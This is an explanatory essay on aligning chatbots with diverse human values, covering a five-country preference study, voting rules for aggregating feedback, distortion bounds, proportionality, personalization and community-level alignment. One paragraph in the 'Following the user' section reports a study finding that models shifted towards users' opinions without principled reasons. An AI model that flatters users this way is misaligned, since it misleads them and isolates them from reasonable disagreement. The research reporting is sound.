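### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each sample was representative by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for help talking to one's mother, and chose between four short answers for each. One was the ordinary answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposing values and one balanced them. Most requests used the scales of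 the Inglehart–Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values.

On the first scale, a traditional answer counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational one as 1. A person's score was the average of their choices. In every country the scores clustered around the middle, but on both scales a substantial share of people leaned clearly toward each end.

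The five countries looked much alike. The same scales separate countries well in surveys about God or abortion, but they did not explain differences between countries on everyday requests. A company would therefore gain little by giving each of these countries its own default answer to such requests.

The researchers then put the requests to 21 models, 20 times each, and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. Only 41 per cent of people matched or exceeded the models' lowest English score on each of the two scales.

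The 41 per cent figure comes from the main analysis, which left out every case in which someone chose Llama's ordinary answer, so it doesn't show that the models suited only 41 per cent of people. Americans chose the ordinary answer 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had a reason to leave these choices out, because the ordinary answer usually gave people a second option on the same side of the scale. But Americans usually chose the kind of answer that the study describes as too narrow, perhaps because they liked its style.

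Leaving out those choices also makes people look more divided than they are. A participant saw about 14 requests on the two scales, or seven per scale if they were split evenly. After removing the ordinary answers, an American's position on a scale is based on about three choices. Someone who picked among the three remaining answers at random would fall to one side of the middle about three times in four. Some of the apparent disagreement is therefore noise, and the study is better evidence that the models were narrow than of how deeply people disagree. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by now.

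### Recording disagreement

Developers usually get several answers by sending a model the same prompt repeatedly. When the researchers told GPT-4o "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, every answer began with "Of course!" and included a question about what the user was thinking about or putting off. Across models, only 15 per cent of four-answer sets included at least one traditional answer, and 30 per cent included at least one expressing survival values.

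Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The two shares rose to 60 and 53 per cent. In the procrastination example, one answer suggested spending five minutes on the task, and another said life isn't all about productivity.

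To test whether more varied answers help a model learn, the researchers trained Llama models to favour each of the four values. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers and later judged the results. In one comparison, a large Llama model was trained to favour traditional values using ordinary answers from 21 models. GPT-4o judged it more traditional than the original model 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. With the more varied answers, the figure was 82 per cent. Using GPT-4o for both tasks is reasonable here, because the test was whether a model could learn a given preference at all. The result does not show that users would notice the difference.

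For the dataset, 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the requests, which lets researchers see disagreement directly. But ten people are too few to measure a country's opinion. If a population splits 60 to 40, a random group of ten will tie or favour the less popular side about 37 per cent of the time.

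The annotators were not a random sample. All of them had to know some English, 69 per cent of those in India were men, and about 77 per cent of the Americans had a post-secondary qualification. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues built a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but warn against treating it as fully representative.

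The choice of topics limits the dataset more. The researchers used a model to write the shared requests and told it to avoid politics, health and human rights, among other subjects. Annotators could raise religion, family or politics in their own requests, but nobody else judged the answers to those requests. This makes the dataset least useful for studying the subjects on which people probably disagree most.

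An earlier dataset, PRISM, has the opposite strengths. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers across 75 countries and encouraged them to discuss controversial subjects. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants described their values, wrote a short "constitution" for an ideal AI, and rated answers from up to four models from "Terrible" to "Perfect". PRISM therefore contains much more information about why each person might prefer an answer. But it has only 27,172 comparisons, nearly all in English, and no two people judged the same request. The British and American samples had 300 people each and matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, while the other countries averaged about a dozen people each.

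### One score for everyone

A dataset that records disagreement won't help if the training method ignores it. Ordinary preference training gives each answer a single score, fitted to everyone's choices together. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a model free to give each answer any score, conditions that real training only approximates.

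The Borda count is one aggregation rule among many, and other rules can give different results. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, illustrate this with 23 voters who rank three options. Their numbers also work for the 24-year-old who wants to rent a flat. A chatbot could tell her to stay at home ("Stay"), tell her to go ("Go") or set out both sides ("Both"). Suppose 23 people rank these answers as follows:

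| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stay | Go | Both |
| 4 | Stay | Both | Go |
| 9 | Go | Both | Stay |
| 4 | Both | Stay | Go |
| 2 | Both | Go | Stay |

The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so Both wins with 25 points, ahead of Go with 24 and Stay with 20. Under instant-runoff voting, Both drops out because it has the fewest first choices, and Stay then beats Go by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the answers two at a time. Both beats Stay by 15 to 8, Go beats Both by 13 to 10, and Stay beats Go by 12 to 11, so each answer loses to one of the others. The method discards the narrowest majority, which is Stay's over Go, and Go wins.

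Each of the three answers wins under one of the rules, although nobody's preferences change. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, the only rules that meet a short list of reasonable conditions let one person dictate the result. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose a rule openly and defend it instead of accepting whichever one their training formula implies.

A reasonable defence of the Borda count is that it favours answers that few people strongly reject. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note the usual complaint that such answers can be bland, and they also describe a problem with near-copies. If the daughter's chatbot produces a second, slightly reworded version of Both, and people split evenly between the two versions, Go wins with 37 points to 36.5 for each version of Both. The extra version adds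 nothing new but changes the result. Since language models often repeat themselves, the winner can depend on which answers a developer happened to generate.

People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the nine people who rank Go first falsely put Both last, Go beats Both by 24 points to 23. A rater who knew how the training worked would have a reason to exaggerate.

### What comparisons leave out

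A comparison shows which answer a person prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose including the information lowers satisfaction by one point for each of 80 richer students and raises it by 20 points for each of 20 poorer students. Total satisfaction would rise by 320 points, but 80 per cent of the comparisons would favour the answer without the information, so the chatbot would learn to leave it out.

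Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad such losses can get. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average satisfaction any policy could achieve to the average a training method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the average satisfaction they might have had.

In their model, satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how reliably people choose what they like more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0.5 picks the better one about 92 per cent of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

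(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5 the limit is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get about 40 per cent of the satisfaction they could have had. The limit rises with β because people who choose very consistently reveal less about how strongly they feel. Someone with a slight preference gives the same answer every time, and so does someone with a strong one.

For large β, the distortion of ordinary preference training is at least about twice this limit. The distortion can grow exponentially with β when the trained model must also stay close to the earlier one, as developers usually require. An alternative called Nash learning reaches the limit by searching for a way of answering that no other way would beat in a vote, mixing several answers if necessary. In the example with 23 people, it would answer Go 64 per cent of the time, Stay 27 per cent and Both 9 per cent.

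These are worst cases for imaginary populations, and they do not show how far any existing chatbot falls short. Collecting more comparisons from each person could also help. Halpern and colleagues report that two per person can be enough, under certain conditions, to work out which types of people a population contains, and the typical annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons.

### A country split 60 to 40

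Suppose 60 per cent of a country wants one answer to a question, 40 per cent wants the opposite, and everyone asks the chatbot once. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Majority who get the answer they want | Minority who get the answer they want | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority's answer | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Answer at random, in proportion to opinion | 60% | 40% | 52% |
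| Follow each user, reading 90% of them correctly | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The 52 per cent comes from 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4. Answering in proportion is fairer to the minority, but it suits fewer people overall than always giving the majority's answer. Adapting to each user's preference suits nearly everybody if the system infers preferences well. It suits more people than the majority's answer whenever the system is right about more than 60 per cent of users.

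Ordinary training can end up close to either of the first two policies. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for an ideal case:

new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(s × score)

Here s is how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. If the earlier model gave each answer half the time, the new one gives the majority's answer 60 per cent of the time at s = 1, 88 per cent at s = 5 and 98 per cent at s = 10. The choice of s therefore determines how often the minority gets its answer, even though it looks purely technical. Nash learning has the best guarantee for average satisfaction, but on a question with only two answers it always gives the majority's answer, so 40 per cent of people can end up never getting the answer they prefer.

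Being outvoted on one question may not matter much, but it does matter if the same people are outvoted on every question. Suppose a model gives the majority's answer to 100 such questions, and 40 per cent of people disagree with it each time. If that 40 per cent is chosen at random for each question, the answers suit a typical person on about 60 questions, and only about 2 people in 100 get fewer than 50 answers that suit them. If it is the same 40 per cent each time, none of the answers suit them and all 100 suit everyone else. The average is 60 per cent in both cases, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would see no difference.

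Proportionality is the principle that a group's share of the decisions should roughly match its share of the population, much as a party with 40 per cent of the vote gets about 40 per cent of the seats under proportional representation. Here the minority would get its way on 40 of the 100 questions. Average satisfaction would fall to 52 per cent, the same as for random answers, but the minority would no longer lose on every question.

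Even that loss disappears if the 40 questions are the ones the minority cares about most. Siding with the minority raises total satisfaction whenever its members care more than 1.5 times as much as the majority's members, because 40 × 1.5 = 60. But a developer with only comparisons doesn't know who cares more.

Proportionality is also hard to apply to a chatbot. Someone has to decide what counts as one question, and a minority whose views prevail on 40 questions about recipes and holidays has not received a fair share if its views never prevail on religion. Some protections should not depend on a group's size. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the population is entitled to accurate answers about its history every time. Proportionality is most useful where one answer has to serve everybody, such as the default in a school's chatbot that gives every pupil the same lesson.

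### Showing the range

A chatbot can avoid choosing a side by presenting several views, an approach that Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting the views with multi-winner voting rules, which pick a small set of options that together represent the voters. In the country split 60 to 40, such a rule could pick two answers, one for each side.

Setting out both sides works well for explaining a dispute but less well for resolving one. If the daughter asks an assistant to book a viewing of the flat, it either books it or doesn't. Some people also object to seeing both sides. In the example with 23 people, 13 preferred the answer "Go" to one that set out both.

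### Following the user

Personalization, which adapts a model's answers to the person using it, does best in the table. Adapting to groups can bring some of the same benefit. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth extended Nash learning so that a system can give different answers to different, possibly overlapping groups (*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, 2026). They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93 per cent of the satisfaction it would have had under the best single policy for it, instead of 78 per cent.

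The method needs somebody to list the groups in advance, and the system must know who belongs to them. If it infers the daughter's values from her religion or surname, it may stereotype her. Suppose 80 per cent of people of her faith think unmarried daughters should stay at home. A system that gives all of them the traditional answer is right for four in five but wrong for the internal minority, and people who doubt the rule may be the most likely to ask about it. Asking her what she wants would be better than guessing.

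An assistant that reads her correctly can still isolate her by always agreeing with her. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a model can reflect a population's views on average while only telling each user what they already believe. In their small tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested questions, the models often moved towards the user's opinion and scored poorly on giving principled reasons for the change. The researchers want a model to mention reasonable disagreement and to change its position only in response to a new argument or new evidence. They admit that somebody has to decide what counts as a principled reason.

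The simulations by Tomašev and colleagues contain a related "trust trap". People in their model use an assistant more when its record of their values matches what they currently believe. A user can therefore keep trusting an assistant that matches their views, even as society changes and neither the user's views nor the assistant's record reflects those changes. The company would see heavy use and take it as a sign of success.

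Personalization also can't settle choices that affect other people. The daughter's prospective landlord may ask his own assistant to write an advert that excludes unmarried women. If each assistant adopts its user's values, his will help exclude her while hers helps her apply. LaCroix distinguishes the people on whose behalf a system acts from the people it affects, who often have little power to correct it. The landlord's assistant acts for him but affects the daughter, and his preferences can't decide whether he may exclude her, though a law against discrimination might.

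When a decision is mainly the user's to make, following the user still seems the best of these policies, as long as the assistant is honest that others disagree. The case for this weakens as more of the consequences fall on other people.

### Letting communities set the rules

Some researchers would give communities more say instead of letting either the company or the individual set the norms. Leibo and colleagues start from appropriateness, meaning the conduct that people in a particular setting accept as fitting. A joke that suits a comedy forum may not suit a company's technical support forum, and the same person can approve of it in one and object to it in the other. Forum moderators apply both written rules and a sense of how their community has handled earlier disputes. Leibo and colleagues argue that a chatbot faces a similar task, except that it has to moderate its own writing.

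This makes the context part of the question, whereas a single score for "what people prefer" mixes all contexts. Leibo and colleagues also discuss decentralised post-training, in which many parties, rather than one company, would do the later training that shapes a model's conduct. Different communities could then use different chatbots, just as forums already have different rules, and nobody would have to find one answer for the whole country.

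In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) call community-level alignment a "middle ground" between one model for everyone and a separate model for each person. They argue that members of a community share many values, and that combining their behaviour gives a clearer signal than one person's sparse data. Their test contains 12,149 items and covers 6,919 Reddit communities. For each item, a model reads a profile of the community. In one of the tasks, it then picks which of about four comments the community's members liked best.

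The 17 models chose correctly only 30 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for random guessing. They did worse on small communities than on popular ones, so community-level alignment may work least well for the minorities it is supposed to help. In another task, GPT-4o identified which of several communities had produced a pattern of votes 84 per cent of the time. A model can therefore identify a community fairly well even when it predicts that community's preferences poorly.

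Even these smaller communities were far from unanimous. On average, votes were spread about as widely as if three comments had been equally popular. Reddit reports only a comment's net score, so the researchers had to estimate the votes, which may account for some of the spread.

Votes on Reddit are also doubtful evidence of a community's norms. Many members read without voting, visitors can vote, and people upvote comments for being funny. Lin and Wei built part of each profile from the 50 most popular posts, a method that can leave out members whose views rarely win votes. The test therefore measures agreement with a community's most active participants, who have no authority to speak for the other members.

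A community that wrote its own rules for a chatbot would need a better way to decide who speaks for it. Reddit's moderators can remove posts and ban members, but members don't usually elect them. People who dislike a rule may also have the least say in changing it, as at Santa Clara Pueblo. Leaving a family's congregation is much harder than leaving an online forum.

The daughter may belong to that congregation, a professional association and a forum for people moving to the new city, and each could set different rules for the same chatbot. Lin and Wei find that training on community preferences helps a model predict individuals' survey answers, partly because a person can be described as a mixture of communities. Predicting someone's answers, however, doesn't determine which community's rules the chatbot should follow. If the daughter picks the community herself, the arrangement is close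 to personalization, but if her parents or the company pick it, they may also be deciding whether the chatbot helps her move out.
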